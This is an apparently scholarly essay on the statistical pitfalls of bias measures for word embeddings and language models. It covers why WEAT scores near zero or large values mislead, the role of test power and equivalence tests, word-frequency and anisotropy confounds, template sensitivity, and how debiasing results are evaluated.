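Suppose an association test compares words for old people with words for young people, and the double difference is zero. The model may link neither group with unpleasantness. It may link both with unpleasantness equally, in which case the subtraction removes the shared association. It may place "pensioner" near unpleasant words and "veteran" near pleasant ones, so that the words for old people cancel one another out before the comparison with young people. Or the model may be biased against old people and the test too weak to detect it.

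A score that is near zero or not statistically significant fits all of these explanations. Researchers still tend to treat zero as the mark of an unbiased model. For example, *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had language models rate two varieties of Dutch, one of them a street language shared by people of several ethnic backgrounds. It then tested whether the gap between the ratings differed from "the neutral, unbiased value of zero". A model that rated both varieties equally low would also score zero. This problem hardly affects the study, because almost all of its scores differed significantly from zero, but it would affect how to interpret any model that did score zero.

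### Opposite associations that cancel

Schröder and colleagues prove that the WEAT effect size can be zero even when the words in the test are biased. This invented example compares two hospital jobs (X) with two office jobs (Y), using male words (A) and female words (B) as the attribute sets.

| Target word | Male words (A) | Female words (B) | Word score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
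| nurse | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| manager | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| secretary | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |

Each of the four words leans clearly towards one gender. But the hospital jobs and the office jobs both have an average score of −0.05, so d is exactly 0. If the researcher had put "surgeon" and "manager" in one set and "nurse" and "secretary" in the other, the averages for the same model would have been 0.20 and −0.30. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.29, so d would have been 1.73, the highest value possible with four words.

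Here the pattern is visible only in the individual word scores. The two-by-two table of averages, which exposes a shared association, shows both kinds of job leaning only slightly, by 0.05, towards female words.

The general proof uses the same arrangement. Take X = {t₁, t₂} and Y = {t₃, t₄}, and suppose that s(t₁) = s(t₃) and s(t₂) = s(t₄). The two averages are then equal and d is 0, provided that s(t₁) and s(t₂) differ, since otherwise the standard deviation would be 0 as well. It remains to show that embeddings can meet these conditions without being neutral. Let A and B contain one word each, a and b, and let every embedding have length 1, so that a cosine is just a product:

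s(t) = t · a − t · b = t · (a − b)

The scores of t₁ and t₃ are therefore equal whenever

(t₁ − t₃) · (a − b) = 0

Two different targets have equal scores only if the line between them is at right angles to the line between the two attributes. This places no limit on how large the scores are. With a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 1, 0), the targets (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) both score 0.6, and the targets (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.6, −0.8) both score −0.6. Putting one target from each pair in X and the other in Y gives d = 0.

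Schröder and colleagues hold that a bias score should take its "no bias" value, b₀, only when every single item is unbiased:

b(T, A) = b₀ if and only if s(t, Aᵢ) = s(t, Aⱼ) for every t in T and every pair of groups i and j

Their reason is that a biased word can do harm even if another word offsets it in the average. The effect size d breaks this rule because it can be zero for a biased set of words. It is also undefined for a perfectly neutral set. If every target word were equally close to male and female words, all the word scores and their standard deviation would be 0, so d would be 0 divided by 0.

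The average of the absolute word scores, for example, does meet the condition, and it is 0.25 in the example above. But by this measure, as by the strict definition of bias, almost any real model would have some bias.

WEAT's score of zero is correct in this example, because the hospital jobs as a set are no more associated with men than the office jobs are. It is a mistake, though, to conclude from that score that the four words carry no gender bias.

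CrowS-Pairs has the same weakness. A model that strongly prefers the stereotypical sentence in half of the pairs and the other sentence in the rest gets the ideal score of 50, the same score that a model with no preference should get.

### Bias in the spread

Two groups can have the same average and still differ in spread. If the word scores are 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 for one group and −0.30, 0.10 and 0.50 for the other, both average 0.10 and d is 0. WEAT uses the spread only in the denominator of d, where it pools the two groups.

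Such a difference can be a bias in itself. Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of socially subordinate groups as more alike than members of dominant groups. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, looked for the same tendency in a 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked for texts of about 30 words on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats such as a biography or a horror story. They ran each of the 104 prompts 500 times, producing 52,000 texts. They then used BERT to turn each text into an embedding and calculated the cosine between the embeddings of every two texts from the same prompt. A high average cosine means the texts about a group resemble one another.

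ChatGPT's texts about African Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations of the cosines. The gap was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the person belonged to a minority, which explains part of the difference. But Lee and colleagues still found the gap when they looked only at texts about hardship, and when they looked only at the other texts. They also found the differences by race with all six alternative measures of similarity.

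Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations. Among Asian and White Americans, even the direction of the gender difference depended on which model produced the embeddings. The margins of error are narrower than they should be, because the analysis treats nearly 13 million pairs as independent observations although they come from only 52,000 texts.

Later findings are mixed. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by Lee and a co-author, did not use embeddings. It measured how much GPT-4's answers varied when the model completed prompts with a single word or expression. The bias changed greatly with small changes to the prompt, which suggests that the earlier result may partly reflect the models that produced the embeddings. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty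 Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Five of the six showed the bias for race and five showed it for gender, and randomness in the models' word choice did not explain it.

Other groups of people show similar effects. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models wrote self-descriptions while playing different people. The descriptions they wrote as nonbinary people were significantly less varied, while those they wrote as men were among the most varied. But the dominant group is not always measured as the most diverse. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) subtracts the average similarity between groups from the average within a group. For one image generator, this gap was larger for White faces (0.107) than for Asian ones (0.065).

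Comparing the groups' spreads also misses any flattening they share, because it measures only differences between groups. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) instead compared models with people and found that the models' answers were less diverse for every demographic group.

### When a test fails on flowers and insects

The best-known null results in this field come from May and colleagues, who ran their sentence test on seven encoders, programs that turn a sentence into an embedding. The simplest, CBoW, averages the GloVe embeddings of the sentence's words, and the newest were ELMo, GPT and BERT. All seven are now outdated, but the lesson about null results still applies.

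May and colleagues added two tests of their own to the original WEAT tests. The first, for the "angry black woman" stereotype, compared 15 names typical of White women, such as Emily, with 15 names typical of Black women, such as Latoya. The attributes were words like "shrill", "hostile" and "domineering", and their rough opposites, like "quiet" and "calm".

The second concerned a double bind that psychologists had observed in the workplace. When a woman clearly succeeds in a job associated with men, people find her less likable than a successful man. When her success is uncertain, they find her less competent. The likability test compared sentences such as "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills" with the same sentences about men. The attributes were sentences like "The engineer is honest" and "The engineer is abrasive." The competence test used the shorter "Amy is an engineer."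 A control version placed the names in sentences unrelated to engineering.

The table shows some of the effect sizes. One dagger marks results significant at the 0.01 level, and two mark results that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Test | CBoW | InferSent | GenSen | USE | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, words | 1.50‡ | 1.56‡ | 1.24‡ | 1.38‡ | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
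| Flowers/insects, sentences | 1.56‡ | 1.65‡ | 1.22‡ | 1.38‡ | 0.42‡ | 0.81‡ | 0.62‡ |
| European/African American names, words | 1.41‡ | 1.33‡ | 1.32‡ | 0.52 | −0.40 | 0.60† | −0.11 |
| European/African American names, sentences | 0.52‡ | 1.07‡ | 0.97‡ | 0.32† | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names and career, words | 1.81† | 1.78† | 1.84† | 0.02 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Angry Black woman, words | 1.10† | 1.18† | 1.57‡ | −0.39 | 0.53 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
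| Angry Black woman, sentences | 0.62‡ | 0.98‡ | 1.05‡ | −0.19 | 0.52† | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Competence, control sentences | 0.79‡ | 0.57† | 0.83‡ | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Competence, engineers | 0.84 | 1.42† | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.17† |
| Likability, engineers | 0.51 | 1.33† | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.90 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

The three encoders on the left show the racial bias and the angry Black woman stereotype, while ELMo, GPT and BERT mostly do not. After the correction, the only evidence related to the double bind comes from the control sentences, which link women with incompetence whether or not the sentence mentions a job.

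May and colleagues warn against concluding that the newer models were less biased. Their test, they write, "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence." They add that developers had trained these models on ordinary text without trying to control bias, so a lack of evidence is a poor reason to believe that the bias had gone.

The flower and insect test in the first row of the table gives a stronger reason for doubt. It can serve as a positive control, a test of an association that researchers know to exist, which shows whether the method can detect anything. With single words, BERT scored only 0.22, which was not significant. A model trained on Wikipedia and thousands of books had very likely learned that people like flowers better than insects, so the cosines between BERT's embeddings of single words probably did not reflect what it had learned. If so, its score of −0.11 on race in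 the same kind of test is almost no evidence about racial bias.

ELMo also failed the single-word control. The original WEAT has three race tests with progressively smaller word lists, which should make each test weaker than the last, but ELMo's p-values fell from 0.95 to 0.45 and then 0.08. May and colleagues concluded that ELMo must represent similar words very differently. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) later traced ELMo's apparent lack of bias to a programming error that made the code retrieve embeddings of characters instead of words. With the error fixed, ELMo's score for flowers and insects in sentences rose from 0.42 to 1.18, and ELMo had more significant biases than any of the other four models in the comparison.

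*Mind Your Bias* also found that scores are smaller and less often significant when the test uses embeddings of whole sentences rather than embeddings of the target word within its sentence. The rest of the sentence may obscure the association, so a null result from a whole-sentence test deserves extra caution.

### How large an effect a short list can miss

The permutation test lets us calculate how weak a WEAT is. If each target set has n words, the values of d across all possible regroupings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(2/n). Treating their distribution as a bell curve gives the approximate effect size needed for significance.

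| Words in each target set | Standard deviation of d under regrouping | d needed for p < 0.05 | d needed for p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.33 |

This explains some puzzling results from May and colleagues. BERT's effect size of 0.99 for the likability of engineers is large by convention but not significant, because the test had eight names in each set. GPT's effect size of 0.60 for race is significant because that test had 32. The number of significant results therefore depends partly on how many words the tests use.

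A test's statistical power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size. If the true effect is just the size needed for significance, power is about one half, because the measured value is about as likely to fall below that size as above it. With eight words in each set and a significance threshold of 0.05, a test will therefore miss a large effect of 0.8 about half the time.

BERT's score of 0.05 for race in sentences is somewhat stronger evidence than its single-word result, because BERT passed the sentence version of the flower control with 0.62. But in CBoW, the race effect in sentences was a third as large as the flower effect. If the same ratio held in BERT, a racial bias would score about 0.2. With 32 names in eight sentences each, a score had to reach roughly 0.21 to be significant at the 0.01 level, so the test had only about an even chance of detecting a bias of that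 size.

The embeddings add further uncertainty because each is estimated from a finite amount of text. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) carries this uncertainty through to a cosine score that compares how close Asian and White surnames are to words that cast people as outsiders. To do this, it calculates how much the score changes when any one embedding shifts slightly. The ordinary permutation test treats the embeddings as exact, so it leaves out this error.

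### When a lower score counts as success

Null results matter most in research on "debiasing", the attempt to remove bias from a model. Researchers usually measure a bias, apply a method, and measure again. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), for instance, ranks results on CrowS-Pairs by how close they are to 50. It also reports other evidence, such as a smaller gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences about two occupations.

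In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods that had almost eliminated gender bias by the usual measure, which is a word's position along the direction from "she" to "he".

The first method, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, makes words like "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she". The second, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2018, trains GloVe so that most of the information about gender ends up in the last number of each embedding. Users can then drop that number.

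Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male words by the original measure, such as "burly", and the 500 most female, such as "petite". They had a program sort the words' debiased embeddings into two clusters without any gender information. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean for 92.5% of words with the first method and 85.6% with the second, compared with about 50% for random sorting. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words with a strong original lean and had it predict the lean of 4,000 others.

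| | First method, before | First method, after | Second method, before | Second method, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correct predictions by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

This happens because both methods change how words relate to "he" and "she" but leave most of the words' relations to one another intact. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours were stereotypically male words. This count still correlated with the profession's original bias, at 0.61 for the first method and 0.79 for the second.

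They also repeated three WEAT tests on gender, using first names as the gendered words because the methods had dealt with words like "girl" and "brother" directly. All three results remained significant at the 0.05 level for both methods. A test using "he" and "she" would have suggested that the methods had worked, even though the stereotype was still detectable with names like "John" and "Amy".

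One can object that recoverable gender is not the same as bias, since words for similar jobs, such as caring jobs, would cluster together even in a society without gender stereotypes. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, mention an earlier suggestion that factors other than gender may cause the clustering. This objection weakens the evidence from clusters somewhat, but it applies less to the tests with names, which measure the stereotype itself. Gonen and Goldberg's practical worry also remains, because a program that screens job applications could learn to favour men from words that merely tend to go with men, even if it never used "he" or "she".

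The problem extends beyond old word embeddings. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tested a method that replaces the 100 numbers most closely tied to a trait in 512-number face embeddings. A simple classifier could still predict race, gender and age from the altered embeddings, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

A lower score can prove that a debiasing method worked only if the test is independent of the method. A method that sets the distance between "he" and "she" to zero will get a perfect result on a test of that distance, whatever happens to the rest of the embeddings. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) therefore applied several tests to the same models in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. One method repeatedly trains a classifier to detect gender in BERT's embeddings and removes whatever the classifier used. It cut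 the average size of six SEAT gender scores from 0.62 to 0.20, and none of the six remained statistically significant. On StereoSet, where the ideal is 50, the gender score fell only from 60.3 to 57.3. The SEAT results suggest that the method removed two-thirds of the bias, but the StereoSet results suggest that it removed less than a third.

Before any treatment, GPT-2 had no significant score on any of the six SEAT tests, and the average size of its scores was 0.11, but its StereoSet score for gender was 62.7, further from the ideal than BERT's. Further training on text with the gendered words swapped, which ought to reduce bias, raised the average SEAT score to 0.48 and made three of the six scores significant. The treatment may have created a bias, but it seems likelier that SEAT failed to detect bias that was already there. Ono and colleagues found that nearly all of GPT-2's embeddings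 point the same way. Meade and colleagues conclude that the original null result casts doubt on the test.

A score that loses its significance is weak evidence of improvement. Yarrabelly and colleagues make this point about an earlier debiasing method, whose SEAT results were not significant and so could not show that the bias had shrunk. In a test with eight words per set, if d falls from 0.85 to 0.80, the result stops being significant at the 0.05 level even though d has barely changed. It is better to calculate the change in each word's score and test whether the average change differs from zero.

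### Evidence for no bias

To claim that a model has no bias, a researcher needs evidence that its score is close to zero. Failing to show that the score is far from zero is not enough. The researcher must first set the smallest effect of interest, m, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is above −m and one to show that it is below m. Passing both at the 0.05 level is equivalent to having a 90% confidence interval that lies entirely between −m and m.

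For a WEAT score near zero, that interval is roughly

d ± 1.64 × √(2/n)

BERT's single-word score for male and female names with career words was 0.21, with eight names in each set. The interval runs from about −0.61 to 1.03, so the result is compatible with no association, a large stereotype, or a moderate association in the opposite direction.

Equivalence tests need far more words than most WEATs have. If m is 0.2, conventionally a small effect, even a measured d of exactly 0 fails with fewer than 136 words in each set. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, each set needs about 430 words. With a looser limit of 0.5, about 70 words per set are enough for the same chance. Placing the same eight names in hundreds of sentences does not solve the problem, because it makes the result more precise for those names but gives no information about others.

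Choosing the limit m requires a judgement about harm that statistics cannot provide. In their study of ChatGPT, Lee and colleagues found a gender difference of 0.037 standard deviations, which was highly significant because they had millions of pairs. With m set at 0.1, that difference would count as negligible, but all three differences by race would not. Researchers should set m before they see the results, so that they cannot pick a limit that their score happens to meet.

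An equivalence test addresses only the possibility that the original test was too weak to detect a difference. A model that links both groups equally with unpleasantness would pass, and so would one whose strong opposite associations within each set cancel out, given enough words. The researcher therefore also needs to report each group's average association with each idea and the individual word scores, and to run a positive control on the same model. Ideally, the control should involve an association about as weak as the bias in question, since flowers and insects differ so much that even a fairly insensitive test may detect the difference.

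Even a well-supported null result applies only to the model it came from. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models on moral dilemmas set in a nuclear apocalypse and found gender biases that sometimes went in opposite directions. An average over such models could be close to zero even if most of them were biased.

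## What a large score shows

In GloVe, the largest test of European American and African American names gives an effect size, d, of about 1.4. This is not enough to conclude that GloVe has a strong racial bias learned from hostile text, because d can be large when the gap between two groups is tiny, and rare names tend to score differently from common ones whatever people write about them. The geometry of the embeddings and the wording of the test sentences can also raise a score, lower it or reverse its sign.

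### Why d stops at 2

Call the gap between the two groups' average word scores Δ, and let V be the variance (the squared standard deviation) within each set, averaged over the two sets. If the sets are equally large, each group's average lies Δ/2 from the overall average, so the variance of all the scores together is V + Δ²/4. Dividing the gap by the square root of this variance gives

d = Δ / √(V + Δ²/4)

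If every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another, V is 0 and d is 2, whether the gap between the two scores is 0.5 or 0.0005. Any variation within the sets increases the denominator, so d always lies between −2 and 2. Schröder and colleagues prove the same limit by writing d as 2/m times the sum of the standardized scores of the m words in X and showing that this sum cannot exceed m.

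Some invented values show how little d reveals about the gap:

| Gap Δ | Standard deviation within each set | d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.79 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.79 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.11 |

The same thing happens in real results. In GloVe, the largest race test and the illness test have almost the same d (1.40 and 1.38), but the double difference is 0.04 for race and 0.09 for illness.

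The limit also distorts comparisons between large values. The convention that 0.8 is a large effect comes from a version of d that divides only by the spread within the groups and has no maximum. Converted to that version, a WEAT score of 0.8 becomes 0.87, 1.5 becomes 2.27 and 1.81 becomes 4.25. Scores of 1.5 and 1.81 therefore look similar on WEAT's scale, although the separation is nearly twice as large at 1.81.

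Schröder and colleagues found a case in which d was higher even though the two groups were less clearly separated. They used DistilBERT to score job titles that people associate with men or with women, with 25 pairs of gendered words such as "man" and "woman" as attributes. The two groups' scores were clearly apart on a short list of jobs but only almost separable on a longer list, which had the higher d.

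The effect size d can rise even when the gap between the group means shrinks and the groups start to overlap. Suppose five of ten male jobs score 0.05 and five score 0.45, while the female jobs have the same scores with a minus sign. The groups do not overlap, and d is 1.56. Now suppose nine male jobs score 0.10 and one scores −0.10, with the signs reversed for the female jobs. One job in each group now has the opposite sign from the rest, and the gap between the means has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.16, but d has risen to 1.60.

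Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but cannot measure its size. They add that a large difference in the effect size d can still be informative. In the original GPT, male and female jobs had similar scores, and d was low.

Reporting the gap itself solves the problem within one model, but not between models. Scale the attribute embeddings to length 1, and let â and b̂ be their averages for A and B. Schröder and colleagues show that a word's score is then

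s(t, A, B) = cos(t, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

The cosine is at most 1, so the score cannot exceed |â − b̂|, the distance between the two averages. A score of 0.15 is 75% of the maximum in a model where that distance is 0.2, but 15% in a model where it is 1.

Across ten models, Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 (DistilRoBERTa) to 5.206 (XLNet). A distance of 5.206 is impossible under the formula, because two averages of embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so they probably used unscaled embeddings. The figures therefore show that models place gendered words very differently, but they are not reliable as maximum scores. Schröder and colleagues count it in the effect size's favour that its limits are the same in every model, but the job titles show that values between those limits are still not comparable.

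### Tests on single words

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) describes the extreme case of one word in each set. A set of one word has no variation, so d is always 2 or −2.

| Targets | Attributes | Test statistic | d | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2 | "door" is more male |
| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2 | "door" is more female |
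| dog / cat | womanly / manly | 0.001 | 2 | "dog" is more female |

Ethayarajh and colleagues report p = 0 for all three and call such results highly significant. But two words can form only two groupings, so p is 0.5 when the real grouping is counted, and none of these results is significant. The original WEATs have at least six words in each set, which allows many more groupings.

The reversal for "door" is harder to dismiss. WEAT's p-value does not measure how much a result depends on the choice of attribute words. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) object that WEAT and MAC treat averages as if they were individual data points. When they generated data from a model without the bias in question, they easily obtained similar results. They propose a statistical model that keeps the individual similarities and estimates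 the uncertainty at several levels.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trace an error to the cosine, which divides the dot product of two embeddings by their lengths. In GloVe and skip-gram embeddings (a kind that word2vec produces), a word's length depends on how common the word is. Suppose a target word has a dot product of 6 with each of two attribute words, x and y. In these models, equal dot products mean that the target is equally tied to both in the training text. If the target has length 4, x has length 3 and y has length 5, the cosines are 6/12 = 0.5 and 6/20 = 0.3, a difference of 0.2 in favour of x. A second target with cosines half as large, 0.25 and 0.15, has a difference of 0.1. The double difference is therefore 0.1, although each target is equally tied to x and y.

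The error is small for attribute words of similar frequency, such as "boy" and "girl", but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be equally common. The proof assumes one word in each attribute set and embeddings that perfectly reproduce the statistics of the text, and it shows that a neutral word can get a nonzero score. This result is weaker than the paper's claim that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, because the same error could also hide a real bias.

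### An alternative measure

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA), which doesn't divide by the length of the target word. For one pair of attribute words, it is

RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

With several pairs, RIPA uses a single direction that captures as much of their differences as possible. With one pair, x and y, RIPA on skip-gram embeddings is in the ideal case proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of w near x and its probability near y. Researchers can therefore compare embeddings with the text they were trained on, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for Wikipedia. The table gives the average strength of the gender association, ignoring its direction.

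| Words | In the text | In the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random words, presumed neutral | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 164 words with gender in their meaning, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |

For "nurse", the association with women rose from 0.19 in the text to 1.05 in the embeddings. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute such increases to indirect similarity, since embeddings also place two words close together when the words share many neighbours. A large score may therefore overstate the association in the text. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because the comparison relies on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate.

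RIPA still subtracts, so a word tied equally to x and y scores zero. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) points out that RIPA also needs attribute words that come in pairs, which pleasant and unpleasant words do not. A single direction can also be a poor summary of many pairs. When Schröder and colleagues computed a gender direction for BERT, it mostly reflected two unusual pairs out of 25.

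RIPA has no significance test either. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the embeddings alone are not enough for one, because the chance that an association is spurious depends on how often the words occur together in the text.

### Rare names and common names

In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) show how word frequency can be mistaken for prejudice. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn evenly from all the areas, then continued its training separately for each area on 500,000 local tweets. They ran the WEAT on European American and African American names in each local model. They ran the whole procedure five times and averaged the results.

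They then compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes or conditions in the same areas. The table gives the standardized coefficients, with an asterisk for p < 0.05. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Association Test on race | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.06 |
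| Reported warmth towards White over Black people | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 |

None of these results was significant once van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of African American names among all the test names in the tweets. Without that control, the first two rows look like good evidence that WEAT detects local prejudice, but the negative signs in the other three mean that areas with more resentment, opposition or segregation had less anti-Black bias as measured by WEAT.

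Their explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place words near others of similar frequency. Where few Black people live, their names are rare in the tweets and end up closer to the unpleasant words. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that WEAT was only a noisy measure of how rare the names were. This explanation fits the first row well, but not the last, where the coefficient is −0.12 with either set of controls. The control may also remove some real differences in attitudes, if these are correlated with how often people mention Black names.

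Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, isolated the effect of word frequency. They used eight female and eight male words to score every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, more than 222,000 words. In both GloVe and skip-gram embeddings, the most common words tended to be closer to the male words than to the female ones. To check whether this reflected a real pattern in the articles, they shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, which should have removed every association.

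Words with more than about 10,000 occurrences still leaned male after shuffling, with large effect sizes in both kinds of embedding on average over five shuffles. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram. Common words probably leaned male because they resemble the male words in frequency. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and "she" only 3.5 million.

Valentini and colleagues compare this with a score computed directly from counts:

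bias = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

Here P(x | A) is the probability of finding the word x near the words in A. If "engineer" has a probability of 0.0002 near female words and 0.0004 near male ones, its score is log 0.5 = −0.69, which indicates a male lean. The score showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male at all frequencies. But it counts only words that occur near each other, so it misses indirect associations through synonyms.

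Both embedding scores in this experiment are for single target words. In a double difference, a distortion that depends on target-word frequency should largely cancel if the words in X and Y are equally common. Matching the two sets by frequency is therefore a useful precaution, though it is difficult for names when one group's names are rare in the text.

### When embeddings point the same way

Embeddings in RoBERTa and BERT, like those in GPT-2, mostly point the same way. Ono and colleagues also measured average cosines of 0.95 in RoBERTa and 0.82 in BERT, compared with 0.19 in GloVe and 0.06 in word2vec. The average would be near 0 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. This uneven spread, or anisotropy, distorts d when words differ in how far they follow the dominant directions, because those differences can hide differences in meaning.

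The correction that Ono and colleagues apply is called whitening. From up to 100,000 samples per model, they estimate the average embedding, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. They then transform each embedding x in the test:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Whitening shrinks the directions in which embeddings vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. Suppose embeddings consist of two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1. After subtracting the average, two words have embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 0.98. Whitening divides the first number by 10, giving (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.

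Of the 70 test results, 29 gained significance, lost it, or moved by more than 0.5. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from the race tests. The examples below include a version of RoBERTa with additional training that spreads its embeddings more evenly.

| Model | Test | d before | d after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Race, 32 names each | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| BERT | Race, 16 names each | 1.19 | 0.31 |
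| GPT-2 | Race, 16 names each | 0.94 | −0.33 |
| GPT-2 | Mental and physical illness | −0.01 | 1.55 |
| Retrained RoBERTa | Race, 16 names each | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Retrained RoBERTa | Instruments and weapons | 1.47 | 0.15 |

The last row is a reason to doubt the correction as well. Whitening made the retrained RoBERTa fail the instruments and weapons test, which serves as a positive control, and it did not improve this model's agreement with human ratings of word similarity. The amount of anisotropy is also a poor predictor of how much whitening changes the results. Five of BERT's ten results gained or lost significance, but only one of the ordinary RoBERTa's did, although RoBERTa's embeddings are more similar to one another than BERT's are.

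Ono and colleagues estimated the correction from one collection of text and did not test other settings. They sensibly recommend reporting scores with and without the correction.

### The wording of the sentences

Scores from tests that use sentences also depend on how the sentences are worded. Adding a short prompt reversed the sign of CLIP's race score. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) found similar changes in text models when they reworded the template sentences of earlier studies without changing the gist. A small group of experts reviewed the new versions.

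In one experiment, Seshadri and colleagues calculated the percentage of traits that RoBERTa linked more strongly with male words than with female ones. They used the method of Kurita and colleagues, which corrects for a model's general preference for words like "he" or "she".

| Sentence | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "[Person] is [trait]." | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[Person] was [trait]." | 66.5% | 71.0% |
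| "[Person] can be described as [trait]." | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Most traits go with women in the present tense and with men in the past tense. But the positive and negative traits moved together, so the wording seems to have shifted the balance between male and female words almost regardless of the trait. A second subtraction, of the second column from the first, would remove most of this instability, leaving differences of only 0.6, −4.4 and 3.4 percentage points, though their sign still changes.

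Seshadri and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa trained to tell positive from negative sentences. They compared seven original templates with 40 rewordings, and the result for gender bias changed in 13 of the rewordings. A significant difference in favour of men disappeared in nine and reversed in one. In the other three, a significant difference appeared where the original template had none.

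Shortening a test word may even reverse the sign of a score. *Mind Your Bias* repeated two tests of stereotypes about Black women on GPT-2 and got the opposite sign from the original study, which it attributes to using compound words like "fried-chicken" in full, where the original used only "chicken". Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared many bias measures and found that results depended heavily on the templates, word lists and method of extracting embeddings. They recommend avoiding embedding-based measures.

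### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs with control groups

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes StereoSet as widely used, but StereoSet's score involves no second group. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023) added a comparison group in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*. If an item compared "lazy" with "diligent" for women, they repeated it for men.

RoBERTa preferred the stereotypical word in 71% of the original gender items and in 64% of the control items. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.95. In 39% of the items that StereoSet would count as stereotypical, the preference was stronger for the control group. Word frequency explains part of this, since the stereotypical words tended to be more common in books, and the difference in frequency correlated with the score at 0.41.

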